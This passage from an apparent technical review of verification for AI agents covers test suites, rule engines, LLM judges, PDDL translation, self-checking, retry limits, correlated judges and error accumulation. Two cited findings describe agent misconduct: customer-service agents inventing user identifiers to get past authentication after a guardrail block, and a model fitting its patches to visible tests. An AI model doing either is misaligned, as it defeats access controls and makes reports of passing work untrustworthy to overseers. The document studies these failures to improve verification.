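A passing test shows that the code is right on the input the test uses, under the conditions of that run. Someone has to write the tests, though many repositories already have them, and running them takes computing time.

If a fault affects 1% of inputs, a test suite that tries 100 inputs chosen at random has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of missing it. Programmers don't choose test inputs at random, so a real suite can do much better or much worse ("When code passes its tests and is still wrong" covers suites in real repositories).

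Checks on answers rather than code have a similar gap. *Grading the Graders* points out that substituting an answer into an equation can confirm that answer but cannot show that no others exist. In the VeriMAP example, substitution exposed the wrong answer −2, but if the problem had had a second correct answer that the executor missed, the check would still have passed.

### Rule engines

A rule engine checks a proposed action, and usually a record of what has happened so far, against a list of written rules. A pass means that the action breaks none of them. Most of the work is in writing the rules, because each check runs as ordinary code and can take milliseconds. In a small pilot study in *VReAct* (2026), simple checks like these made eight of the verification layer's nine corrections and required no model calls.

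Rules can also prevent harm without stopping most useful work. *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (2026) describes a logic-based checker for household safety tasks. Agents that used it took no hazardous actions and met 77.3% of their goal conditions, with 1.1 rounds of correction on average.

A rule engine needs structured facts. *interwhen* (2026) explains that a system can read tool calls and their outputs directly, but has to extract the relevant facts from a model's free-form reasoning before code can check them. If the extraction is wrong, a correct rule can give the wrong verdict.

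Blocking unsafe actions also does not ensure that the agent finishes its task. Dantas and colleagues report a study of customer-service agents in which the guardrail stopped up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks safely and correctly. After a block, the agents often invented user identifiers to get past authentication checks. The study used two fairly small models, and Soteria did far better with Claude Opus 4.6 on similar tasks.

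### Learned scorers and LLM judges

Some requirements, such as clear documentation, are hard to write as a test or rule. A learned scorer can check these instead. It is a model trained on labelled examples to score work, and the gate accepts anything above a threshold. A pass means only that the work resembles examples that people or tests marked as correct. Raising the threshold lowers f, but it also lowers τ. Most of the effort goes into collecting the labels, and errors are most likely on work unlike the examples. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that training made even small models much more accurate at checking their own solutions, and that they could check other models' solutions too.

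An LLM judge is a language model instructed to assess a piece of work. It can assess anything that fits in its input, including a plan, a code change or a full record of the agent's actions. It needs little preparation, and each check requires a model call. A pass means only that the model judged the work favourably, and the work may still be wrong.

*When Verification Fails* (2026) attributes many false acceptances by LLM judges to checking the most prominent condition instead of all of them. It argues that this happens because most training tasks reward a model for finding any supporting evidence, while verification requires every condition to hold. For example, a judge might accept a library upgrade because the new version is installed and the calls look right, even though the agent removed a feature.

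Accuracy also depends on what the judge assesses. In *Compartmentalised Agentic Reasoning for Clinical NLI* (2025), LLM verifiers checked reasoning about clinical statements. They were right 98–100% of the time on claims of cause and effect, but only 20–60% of the time on compositional problems, where several facts have to fit together.

In their survey, Dantas and colleagues found no approach that is sound, complete, practical for long tasks and faithful to the user's meaning without making the agent less useful. Theorem proving and static analysis offer guarantees before anything runs, but only for a program, policy or workflow fixed in advance. Runtime rules can still apply when an agent changes its plan, but their guarantees cover only single actions or short sequences. LLM judges are the most flexible but offer no formal guarantee. The evidence for all of this is thin, and Dantas and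 colleagues give seven of the field's nine main empirical claims their lowest certainty rating because each rests on one or two studies in narrow domains.

### A correct plan for the wrong goal

Before a formal tool can check a plan, somebody has to express the goal in a formal language. Planning researchers mostly use PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A domain file describes the possible actions, and a problem file gives the objects, the starting state and the goal. Language models can write these files from ordinary English, but a mistake in the translation can make even a perfect verifier give the wrong result for the original goal.

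Suppose three blocks are on a table, and a user asks for a tower with A on B and B on C. The model leaves out one of these two conditions.

```
intended goal:     (and (on A B) (on B C))
translated goal:   (on A B)
plan:              pick up A, stack A on B
```

VAL, the plan checker from the Blocks World experiments, accepts this plan. Both actions are possible, and A is on B at the end, as the translated goal requires. VAL has made no error, but B is still on the table and the user does not have the tower.

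Such errors were very common a few years ago. In *Planetarium* (2024), a benchmark for this kind of translation, 94.4% of GPT-4o's descriptions looked valid but only 24.8% were correct. Dantas and colleagues rely on this benchmark when they call specification the field's bottleneck.

Newer models do far better on the same sort of puzzle. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 with up to two rounds of repair in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*. Between 93% and 100% of the models' descriptions were equivalent to the reference, depending on the model, the benchmark and whether the prompt included an example. In the weakest case, all 59 of GPT-5.5's descriptions passed every automatic check, including a planner, the sound plan checker VAL and an LLM critic, yet four described a different problem from the one in the text, a residual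 failure rate of 7%.

Problems that involve time or quantities are harder to assess. In the tests, 93–100% of the two models' descriptions for these problems passed the automatic checks, but only 7–25% matched the reference. A different but equally good description would not count as a match, so the true error rate could be much lower than these figures suggest.

The LLM critic was a poor substitute for the reference. Rosa and colleagues read 24 outputs and compared their judgements with those of the critic, GPT-4.1-mini. It had accepted 9 of the 17 faithful descriptions (τ = 53%) and 3 of the 7 unfaithful ones (f = 43%). These rates are not much better than chance, though the sample is small and the model is weak.

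Some goals stated in everyday language also cannot be translated into formal ones. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) collected 90 informal goals, many of them for testing video games. Half were impossible to express with the available actions and facts, and the correct response was to explain why. Six models from 2025 handled 92–96% of the goals correctly, but each wrote a formal goal for two to four of the 45 impossible ones. A planner would then find a valid plan for a goal that nobody had set. A person may notice the error by reading the formal goal, which is often much shorter than the plan.

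### Translating whole plans for a model checker

*Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to translate the plan as well as the goal. The model first writes a Kripke structure, which is a set of states with the starting states, the allowed moves between states and the facts true in each state. Every fact in the English description becomes a yes-or-no variable. An action changes these variables only if its preconditions hold, and a "stage" variable keeps the actions in order.

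The model then writes the goal in linear temporal logic (LTL), which extends ordinary logic with operators for time, such as G for "always" and F for "eventually". If the plan should achieve a goal, the formula is F(goal). The model checker NuSMV tests whether the structure satisfies the formula. If the translation contains a syntax error, NuSMV returns no verdict.

Ramani and colleagues tested this method on plans from PlanBench, a planning benchmark, and compared it with asking the same language model directly whether each plan was valid.

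| Method | No verdict | Accuracy | Precision | Recall (τ) | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with model checker | 34.6% | 52.1% | 59.2% | 45.5% | 40% |
| GPT-4o directly | 0% | 80.4% | 97.0% | 68.0% | 3% |
| GPT-5 with model checker | 6.9% | 95.9% | 99.4% | 93.3% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5 directly | 0% | 99.6% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 0.5% |

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that were right, and precision is the share of accepted plans that were valid. The values of f follow from the other results. All these rates exclude plans with no verdict. If those count as errors, GPT-5 with the model checker judged about 89% of the plans correctly.

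The formal method did worse than direct judgement with both models, and with GPT-5 it took three times as long. The errors probably came from translating the plans rather than from NuSMV, which can only check the translation it receives. Some of GPT-5's structures passed the check without fully reflecting what the plan was meant to do. The formal guarantees that Ramani and colleagues value therefore apply to a plan only if its translation is accurate. A more practical advantage is that the method produces an explicit model that a person can inspect. It might also do better on plans too long for a language model to follow reliably, which this experiment did not test.

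### Can a model check its own work?

Many agents use the same language model to do a task and to check the result. Checking is easier than solving for many problems, such as Sudoku, and people often expect self-checking to work for that reason. Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, argues that this difference is irrelevant to language models, because they retrieve approximate matches from their training data instead of carrying out a procedure. On this view, a model that checks a solution is guessing again, so it will miss real errors and report ones that don't exist. Kambhampati adds that many reports of success come from tasks such as essay writing, where nobody can say for certain whether the critique was right.

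Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4's ability to check its own answers on an arithmetic puzzle, graph colouring and planning problems. Self-critique made the results worse in almost every domain, largely because GPT-4 rejected many of its own correct solutions. A sound external verifier improved the results substantially. Most of that improvement remained even when GPT-4 received no feedback and just tried again until a solution passed.

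*VerAct* (Nguyen, 2026) reports a larger experiment, with 28,080 episodes and four language models, in which agents had to respect constraints such as medication limits and financial thresholds. Having language models verify their own actions reduced performance by 41%, mainly because of confusion about time (62.9%) and arithmetic errors (33.5%). With a symbolic checker instead of the LLM verifier, agents succeeded in 80.1% of episodes and broke no constraints. Guardrails made of generated code reached only 15.4%. These results are strong evidence for using code to check sums and the order of events, which code can do exactly, but weaker evidence about requirements that nobody can write as code.

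The best evidence on the other side is *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025). With no external verifier, self-critique raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's success on Blocks World problems from 49.8% to 89.3% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 68% to 89.5%. The critique prompt listed what each action requires and had the model go through the plan one action at a time, keeping track of the state. With a majority vote over five critiques, the results came close to those with a perfect verifier. However, success on a hard logistics benchmark rose only from 18.9% to 32.8%, and the smaller Gemma 2 27B did not improve on Blocks World.

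Neither experiment compared how well a model judges its own work in a fresh context, without the reasoning that produced the answer, and in a continued one, so the effect of a fresh context remains unclear. The step-by-step prompt and the newer models are likelier reasons for the difference in results, because Stechly and colleagues also sent each critique as a separate query, and their results got worse.

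Better models reject fewer valid plans. When GPT-4o judged PlanBench plans directly, it rejected almost a third of the valid ones, much like the GPT-4 critic, while GPT-5 rejected fewer than one in 200. However, these plans came from a dataset, and a model may be less accurate when judging plans it wrote itself.

Lu and colleagues measured this difference and found that a judge from a different model family improved results more than one from the same family, while self-checking helped least. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more often one accepted the other's mistakes. Training for reasoning made models better at judging other families' work but also more likely to accept their own wrong answers. Self-checking helped little partly because some models had already checked their work while solving the problem. Qwen3 and DeepSeek models included phrases such as "let me check"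 in 96% and 73% of their solutions, so a second check had less left to find. The models in the study had at most 72 billion parameters and are older than today's best.

A model tends to miss its own mistakes, and those of similar models, because the cause of a mistake often affects the check as well. If a model has learned the wrong default setting for a library function, it will write code that relies on that setting and then see nothing wrong with it. Suppose 60 of a model's 100 wrong answers come from false beliefs like this, and the other 40 are slips. If the model accepts 90% of the first group and 10% of the second when it checks them, f is 58%. A different model that shares the false beliefs behind only 10 of the answers, and so accepts 90% of those 10 but 10% of the other 90, would have an f of 18%.

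Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *FormalJudge*, ask how one probabilistic system can supervise another without inheriting its failures, and propose formal verification. Using a different model as the verifier is easier but only partly solves the problem, because models from different companies learn from much of the same text. The section "Retrying until the verifier accepts: what it can and cannot achieve" gives measured correlations between judges.

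Kambhampati's prediction that self-critique makes results worse no longer holds in general, at least for short planning problems with a careful prompt and a capable model. The case for sound external verifiers is still strong, because even a very accurate LLM judge can misjudge the next piece of work. Code is the better choice where it can check a requirement exactly. For everything else, a judge from a different model family is usually safer, and its f must be measured on mistakes that the agent actually makes.

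## Retrying until the verifier accepts: what it can and cannot achieve

An agent whose work fails a gate can usually try again with little effort. If an upgrade fails its tests, the system can discard the changes and let the agent start again, repeating this until an upgrade passes. This is safe with a sound verifier, but with most verifiers each retry gives a wrong upgrade another chance to pass.

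### The acceptance formula

Suppose an agent attempts one task up to N times and stops as soon as the verifier accepts something. Assume that the attempts are independent and that p, τ and f stay the same throughout. Each attempt then has three possible outcomes:

- accepted and correct, with probability a = τp
- accepted and wrong, with probability f(1 − p)
- rejected, with probability 1 − s, where s = τp + f(1 − p)

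The chance that the first attempt is accepted and correct is a. A second attempt happens only if the verifier rejects the first, so it adds (1 − s)a, a third adds (1 − s)²a, and so on. The sum of these N terms is

P(accepted and correct within N attempts) = (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N)

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves the same formula for a system that makes all N attempts and then picks one accepted result at random.

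The factor 1 − (1 − s)^N is the chance that the verifier accepts one of the N attempts, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The factor a/s is the share of accepted work that is correct. It doesn't depend on N, so retrying doesn't change the residual failure rate, 1 − a/s. The chance of success can't exceed a/s, however many attempts the agent makes.

The table shows this calculation for a verifier with τ = 0.95 and f = 0.10, on a fairly easy upgrade (p = 0.7) and a hard one (p = 0.2).

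| Solve rate p | Attempts allowed | Correct work accepted | Wrong work accepted | Nothing accepted | Residual failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 66.5% | 3.0% | 30.5% | 4.3% |
| 0.7 | 3 | 93.0% | 4.2% | 2.8% | 4.3% |
| 0.7 | 10 | 95.7% | 4.3% | under 0.1% | 4.3% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 19.0% | 8.0% | 73.0% | 29.6% |
| 0.2 | 3 | 43.0% | 18.1% | 38.9% | 29.6% |
| 0.2 | 10 | 67.3% | 28.4% | 4.3% | 29.6% |

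On the hard upgrade, allowing up to ten attempts raises the chance that the agent delivers something from 27% to 96%. It delivers both correct and wrong upgrades more than three times as often, and close to a third of what it delivers is broken. The average number of attempts is only 3.5, calculated as (1 − (1 − s)^N)/s, a formula that also appears in *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026).

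To lower the residual failure rate, something other than N has to change. Among accepted results,

wrong : correct = (1 − p)/p × f/τ

so the verifier improves the agent's own odds by the factor f/τ and no more. For a residual failure rate of 1% at p = 0.7, with τ still at 0.95, f has to come down from 10% to about 2.2%. At p = 0.2 it has to come down to 0.24%. If the tests can't be improved, the agent would have to get about 91% of its attempts right to reach the same 1%.

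### Why late acceptances are less trustworthy

For a single task, the residual failure rate stays the same however many attempts are allowed. But a working system faces a mixture of tasks, and the rate over a mixture rises with the number of attempts. Suppose half of a team's upgrades are like the easy one in the table and half are like the hard one. With one attempt each, 11.4% of the accepted upgrades are wrong, compared with 16.7% when each gets up to ten attempts. Most easy upgrades pass on the first or second attempt, so the later attempts go mainly to the hard ones, where wrong acceptances are common. Of the upgrades that pass on the fifth attempt, about 28% are wrong.

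The number of attempts is therefore useful evidence about whether an accepted answer is correct. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives this relationship for mathematics problems and checks it by having people re-examine answers that a verifier had accepted. False acceptances were more common on problems where the model had needed more attempts to get an answer accepted. LLM judges that re-examined the answers underestimated how common false acceptances were. If a system records the number of attempts, it could send answers that needed many to a person for review.

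### The cost of a wrong acceptance

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan were the first to state this ceiling clearly, in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024). They measured it on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python exercises. Each exercise has a few tests, and HumanEval+ and MBPP+ add many more. The original tests served as the verifier and the extended ones as the truth, so a program that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones was a false acceptance. One exercise is to return the positive numbers in a list. A program by the model CodeGen-6B also converted every number to an integer, which would turn 2.5 into 2, but it passed because the original tests use only whole numbers.

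Stroebl and colleagues found that accepted programs from weaker models failed the extended tests more often. They also estimated the accuracy each model would reach with unlimited attempts, and for a number of models this was below GPT-4o's success rate on a single attempt. Most of the effect came from exercises whose original tests were poor.

They also asked how many attempts are worth making when a wrong acceptance does harm. A correct program earned 1 point, a wrong one that passed lost between 0 and 8 points, and an exercise where nothing passed scored 0. Computation carried no penalty. When a wrong acceptance lost 4 points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they tested.

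The acceptance formula helps explain why the best limit is so low. If a wrong acceptance does c times as much harm as a correct one does good, another attempt is worthwhile only when a > c × f(1 − p). This holds for c up to about 22 for the easy upgrade in the table, but only up to about 2.4 for the hard one. If c is 3, each further attempt at the hard upgrade makes a correct result more likely but still loses value on average. The condition is the same at every attempt, so the choice would be simple if the agent knew p. But an agent seldom knows p, and every rejection is a sign that the task is hard.

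Stroebl and colleagues model this with two kinds of task, using values they observed for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. In their model, 58% of tasks are easy, with a solve rate of 87%, and the rest are hard, with a solve rate of 13%. The tests accept every correct program and 25% of wrong ones. The table shows the results for a task that keeps failing the tests.

| | 1st attempt | 2nd attempt | 3rd attempt |
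|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the task is easy, given the rejections so far | 58% | 17% | 3% |
| Chance that the attempt is correct and accepted | 56% | 26% | 15% |
| Chance that the attempt is wrong and accepted | 11% | 19% | 21% |
| Highest cost c at which the attempt is worthwhile | 5.1 | 1.4 | 0.7 |

By the third attempt, a wrong acceptance is more likely than a correct one. If a wrong program does twice as much harm as a correct one does good, the agent should try once and then escalate. If the harm is ten times the good, the agent should not try at all. Stroebl and colleagues found that this held for almost every model they fitted.

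The exact numbers are not a reliable guide to today's agents, because the models are old, the exercises are tiny, and the researchers assumed that the verifier never rejects correct work. The share of wrong programs also rose much more slowly with the number of attempts for the Code Llama and Command models than for Llama 3.1 70B, and the researchers could not explain the difference. For today's agents too, the retry limit depends on how much harm a wrong acceptance would do. A team that merges upgrades into a hobby project can allow ten attempts, while a team that runs a payment system might stop after one or two.

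### Retries that revise the last attempt

The formula assumes that each attempt starts afresh. But many agents receive the error message and revise what they wrote, so their attempts are not independent.

*Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (Rykhtik, 2026) compares the two kinds of retry in a small experiment. Two small models, Ornith 1.5 9B and Gemma 4 E4B, attempted 72 programming tasks. If a program failed the gate, a set of simple public checks, the model could retry once. Stricter hidden tests determined which programs were correct.

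| | Ornith | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 51.4% | 55.6% |
| One retry from scratch | 59.7% | 62.5% |
| One retry that revises the rejected program | 52.8% | 63.9% |
| Most that any single retry could achieve | 76.4% | 87.5% |

With so few tasks, none of the differences between the first three rows is statistically significant. The last row doesn't depend on the quality of the retries, because an accepted answer is never retried. The gate accepted 17 of Ornith's wrong first answers and 9 of Gemma's, so those tasks would stay wrong even if every second attempt succeeded. The checks were especially weak on 16 of the Python tasks, which had no examples to run, so the gate tested little more than whether the program loaded and contained the right function.

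Revision also gives an agent a way to satisfy the tests without solving the task. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025) had a model read a set of generated tests and revise its patches for real software issues until they passed. Of the 22 patches that passed only after revision, 14 (64%) failed the hidden tests, compared with 50 of the 229 (22%) that had passed without revision. Some of the difference must come from the difficulty of the issues, since the model had already failed on those 22. But when the model could not read the generated tests and was told only whether it had passed, fewer of its patches passed them, which suggests that it had been fitting its patches to those tests. Slightly fewer patches passed the hidden tests too.

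A revision can also break work that was correct. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, describe a repair step by two probabilities, the chance that it fixes a wrong answer and the chance that it damages a right one. If every round includes a repair, the share of correct answers moves towards

fix rate / (fix rate + damage rate)

If repair fixes 30% of wrong answers and breaks 10% of right ones, it helps only when the current answer has less than a 75% chance of being right. The share of answers that the verifier accepts can rise while the share that is correct falls, for example if the verifier's error rates change from round to round.

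On a deliberately difficult version of the GSM8K mathematics problems, Wu and colleagues' stopping rule left 60.6 percentage points more answers correct than five compulsory rounds of repair. The comparison is extreme because damage rates in their experiments reached 94% and the compulsory repairs went ahead regardless of the verifier's output. A loop that revises only rejected work can damage only the correct answers that the verifier wrongly rejects, and there are few of these when τ is high.

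### When attempts fail together

Even fresh attempts will all fail if the model lacks what the task requires. In Iyengar's example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct succeeds in 27% of its attempts at problems from the MATH benchmark. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one correct answer on 96% of the problems. The measured figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

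Adding a second model helps only a little. Gemma-7B tends to get stuck on the same problems as the first model, and their solve rates have a correlation of 0.80. Splitting the attempts between them raises success by 1.6 percentage points, compared with about 5 if their failures were independent. Much stronger systems also share failures to some degree. All 175 agent systems whose results Iyengar examined failed on the same 26 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified.

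Iyengar's method, SPLIT, accounts for these correlations when deciding how to spend a fixed budget. It uses a small pilot of attempts labelled correct or wrong to estimate how difficulty varies between tasks, how far the models share failures, and how often the verifier errs. It then calculates the expected success of each option, such as more attempts, a second model, more calls to the verifier or a stricter threshold. Across benchmarks in mathematics, science and code, a version of SPLIT came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight on tasks outside the pilot. Every fixed rule that Iyengar tested, such as "always use the strongest model", fell at least 2.5 points short of that choice in at least one case.

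SPLIT reports that filtering lowered a coding agent's success rate when it had only one attempt. The 32-billion-parameter agent resolved 32.5% of issues in SWE-bench Verified without a filter, but 25.1% when a language model let through only the patches it rated at least 50% likely to be right. The filter rejected about a quarter of the correct patches, and the agent had no second attempt to replace them. This follows from the formula, because for N = 1 the chance of success is τp, which cannot exceed p. SPLIT used no filter for one attempt, a lenient one for two and a stricter one for four or more.

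The comparison counts a rejected patch as a failure, which suits a benchmark better than a system that can escalate. A team that passes rejected patches to a programmer might accept fewer automatic successes in return for a lower residual failure rate. The filter is harmful only if the team would have had a person read every patch without it, or if a missing patch is as bad as a wrong one.

### More judges, same mistakes

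When one LLM judge is unreliable, a majority vote of several works well if they err independently. But when one judge accepts a wrong answer, the others often do too.

Let T_k be the chance that a majority of k judge calls accepts a correct answer, and F_k the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Iyengar shows that k calls lower the precision ceiling, compared with one call, exactly when

F_k / F_1 > T_k / T_1

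Voting backfires if it multiplies the acceptance rate of wrong answers by more than that of correct ones. Suppose 60% of wrong answers are plausible, and each judge call has a 75% chance of accepting a plausible one and a 5% chance of accepting any other. A single call then accepts 47% of wrong answers, while a very large panel accepts 60%, because it accepts all the plausible ones and none of the others. Suppose also that the judges always agree about correct answers and accept 90% of them, so the panel accepts the same share as a single call. If 40% of all answers are correct (p = 0.4), replacing the single call with the panel lowers the share of accepted answers that are correct from 56% to 50%.

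A large panel can also raise the share of accepted answers that are correct. If each call accepts any correct answer with probability 60%, the panel accepts nearly all of them, and the share rises from 46% to 53% even though the panel accepts more wrong answers than a single call does.

Iyengar tested the condition on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's answers to mathematics problems from MATH-500 and graduate-level science questions from GPQA, sending each verifier call to one of eight LLM judges at random. On MATH-500, moving from one call to a majority of nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, a factor of 1.052, and the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, a factor of 1.026. Wrong answers gained more because a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Measured success changed by between −0.3 and +0.1 percentage points,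 so the eight extra calls per answer did little harm but brought no benefit.

On GPQA, the extra judge calls did help, cutting the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raising the acceptance of correct ones by 7%. Success rose by 1.2 percentage points with 4 attempts per question, 3.3 with 16 and 4.8 with 64. These gains don't account for the resources the extra calls use. When each judge call counted the same as an attempt against a fixed budget, always making nine calls did worse on average than always making one, and the best number depended on the budget.

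Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measures how much independent information such a panel contains. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another. If the average correlation between two judges' errors is φ, then k judges are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. On the main dataset φ was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were right in 90.9% of cases, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right almost always. The correct answer in this dataset is the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed among themselves, so some of the panel's "errors" may be defensible readings. The correlation between judges of code could be higher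 or lower.

A stricter alternative is to require every judge to accept. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, calculates how well this works when the checks share weaknesses. In one example, half of all answers are right, each check accepts every right answer and on average 30% of wrong ones, and the correlation between two checks' verdicts on the same wrong answer is 0.3. Five independent checks would leave 0.24% of accepted answers wrong. With the correlation, 4.7% are wrong, about 20 times as many. The first check removes the obvious errors, so those left for later checks are mostly errors that checks of this kind tend to miss.

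Some errors may get past every check of a given kind, so adding more of those checks can't remove them. If 5% of wrong answers are like this and half of all answers are right, at least 4.8% of accepted answers will be wrong however many checks there are. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a practical example. Benchmarks usually check only the final answer to a mathematics problem, so a solution that reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning still passes. Drawing more samples did not significantly reduce how often this happened, because the reasoning was still not checked.

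Han's results come from theory and simulated data, and real correlations will differ. The resulting recommendation to add a check that works differently is still sensible. For example, after an LLM judge has accepted a library upgrade, running the program on last month's real inputs is likely to reveal more than a second judge would.

### Why f changes when the model does

Stroebl and colleagues found that accepted programs from weaker models are more often wrong. This seems to contradict Iyengar's finding, based on data from the same study, that a wrong program from a stronger model is more likely to pass. On HumanEval, the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a small early model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. Across 17 models, the ranking by f, the share of wrong programs accepted, was almost the same as the ranking by accuracy.

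Both are true, because the first finding concerns the residual failure rate and the second concerns f. Suppose the weak model solves 10% of the exercises and the strong one 90%, and that the tests accept every correct program. In 1,000 attempts, the weak model writes 900 wrong programs, of which about 14 pass alongside 100 correct ones, so 12% of its accepted programs are wrong. The strong model writes only 100 wrong programs, of which 31 pass alongside 900 correct ones, so its residual failure rate is 3.3%. The tests miss a much larger share of the strong model's mistakes, but it makes so few that a smaller share of its accepted programs are wrong.

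LLM judges show the same pattern. In *Variation in Verification* by Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of wrong mathematics answers by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B, so f was 32% for the weaker solver and 83% for the stronger one. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B belong to related families, which may have added to the difference, but the trend held for nearly all the judges in the study. The researchers attribute this trend to the kinds of mistakes solvers make. Weak models contradict themselves or make noticeable slips, while a strong model is more likely to overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from there, so its solution looks sound.

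This also limits how far a verifier can make up for a weak model. With GPT-4o as the judge, Zhou and colleagues found that the gap between Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B shrank from 10.3 percentage points to 2.5 on one group of problems. The judge helped the smaller model more because it could detect more of that model's mistakes. The remaining gap is compatible with the ceiling that Stroebl and colleagues describe.

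The danger for a team running an agent is that it changes the model and keeps the old estimate of f. Suppose an agent has a solve rate of 70% and its upgrades are checked by tests with τ = 95% and f = 5%, so that 2.2% of the accepted upgrades are wrong. If a new model raises the solve rate to 80%, this residual failure rate would fall to 1.3% with f still at 5%, but would rise to 3.8% if the new model's subtler mistakes pushed f up to 15%. In that case the team would see more upgrades pass and fewer escalations, and could not tell from the gate's records that the accepted work had become worse.

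A team can adjust some verifiers for a new model by resetting the passing threshold. Iyengar compared how 19 reward models, a kind of learned scorer, scored wrong answers from two Llama models. At a fixed threshold, the stronger model's wrong answers passed more often with 16 of the 19. After Iyengar reset the threshold for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, the stronger model's wrong answers passed more often with only 9, no more than chance would produce. A fixed set of tests has no threshold to reset, so the team has to write better tests or accept that more wrong answers will pass. In either case, the team first needs a fresh sample of the new model's mistakes, labelled by something more reliable than the verifier.

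## How errors add up over the steps of a task

An agent can be right at almost every step and still fail most long tasks. If a task needs all of its n steps, and each succeeds with probability q independently of the others, the task succeeds with probability qⁿ. At q = 95%, the chance of success is about 60% for ten steps and 0.6% for a hundred. To complete a 100-step task 99% of the time, an agent can make only about one error per 10,000 steps.

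### A gate at every step

Suppose the library upgrade takes 100 steps and the executor gets each one right 99% of the time (p = 0.99). Without gates, the whole upgrade succeeds 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the time. Now give each step its own check, with τ = 95% and f = 10%, and let the executor retry until the check accepts. By the acceptance formula from the previous section, the share of accepted steps that are correct is

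τp / (τp + f(1 − p)) = 0.9405 / 0.9415 ≈ 99.89%

A check that misses one wrong step in ten still cuts the error rate per step from 1% to about 0.1%, which gives a success rate of about 90% over 100 steps. The extra work is small, since the 100 steps take 106 attempts on average.

The gain depends on retries. The check wrongly rejects 5% of correct steps, so an agent that stopped at the first rejection would complete all 100 steps only 0.2% of the time. With up to three attempts per step, 88% of runs finish correctly, 10% finish with an error somewhere, and 2% stop and escalate after the check rejects a step three times.

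A single gate at the end with the same τ and f does nearly as well on this task. About 85% of the upgrades it accepts are correct, but the agent has to do the whole upgrade 2.4 times on average. The difference grows with the number of steps. Over 500 steps, gates at every step give a success rate of 59%, while only 6% of the work a final gate accepts is correct. In practice, a final check may have a lower f than the step checks because it can run the finished program.

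Even with a gate at every step, reaching 99% over 100 steps would require f to be just under 1%. The calculation also assumes that the agent can retry any step, that errors at different steps are independent, that every step has its own check, and that p, τ and f stay constant.

### Where the assumptions fail

Agents can't retry irreversible steps, and even when every step is reversible, an early wrong decision can affect all the later ones. Suppose that at step 5 the agent replaces an old function for saving records with a new one that silently drops duplicates, and the next 95 steps use the new function consistently. The tests for each file pass because their data contains no duplicates. The later checks only test whether each step is consistent with the decision made at step 5, so they don't detect that the decision was wrong, and retrying a later step, such as step 60, doesn't fix it.

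Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentRewind* that such errors spread through both the agent's context and its environment, which makes them hard to reverse. Their system saves matching checkpoints of both, so the agent can return to an earlier state and continue with information from the failed attempt. This raised success rates on long tasks with several models and harnesses, but the agent still has to discover that the early decision was wrong.

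Other errors appear only when steps are combined. One step might make a function return a list while another, in a different file, still expects a single value. Each file can still pass its own tests. If a fifth of the executor's errors are of this kind, f cannot fall below 20%, and success over 100 steps cannot exceed about 81% with τ at 95%, even if the checks catch all the other errors. Finding these errors requires checking a larger piece of work, for example by running the whole program.

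An agent may notice a mistake later and fix it, so the formula qⁿ, which treats every error as fatal, can underestimate its success rate. *ReflectPO* (2026) measured how often Qwen3-8B, a small open model, recovers in this way on two benchmarks whose tasks involve many tool calls. According to an LLM judge, 79% of runs on one benchmark and 96% on the other contained at least one error. The agent later corrected 19% of its wrong steps, and it corrected every error in 14% of the runs that had any. If the executor in the example corrected 19% of its errors, its success rate without gates would rise from 37% to 44%.

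Stronger models probably recover from errors more often. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), researchers at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, read 63 failed runs by an early GPT-4 model and a later one. They found that newer models were much better at adapting to mistakes than earlier ones, which tended to repeat failed actions.

The number of steps alone is therefore a poor guide to success. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) notes that agents controlling a physical or simulated body can break down after a few actions, while web agents can remain robust over a similar number. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, treats the assumption that errors are independent as a useful baseline rather than an established law. Actual runs tend to either go well or go badly off course, and researchers cannot yet reliably predict what sends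 them off course.

### MAKER: a million steps without an error

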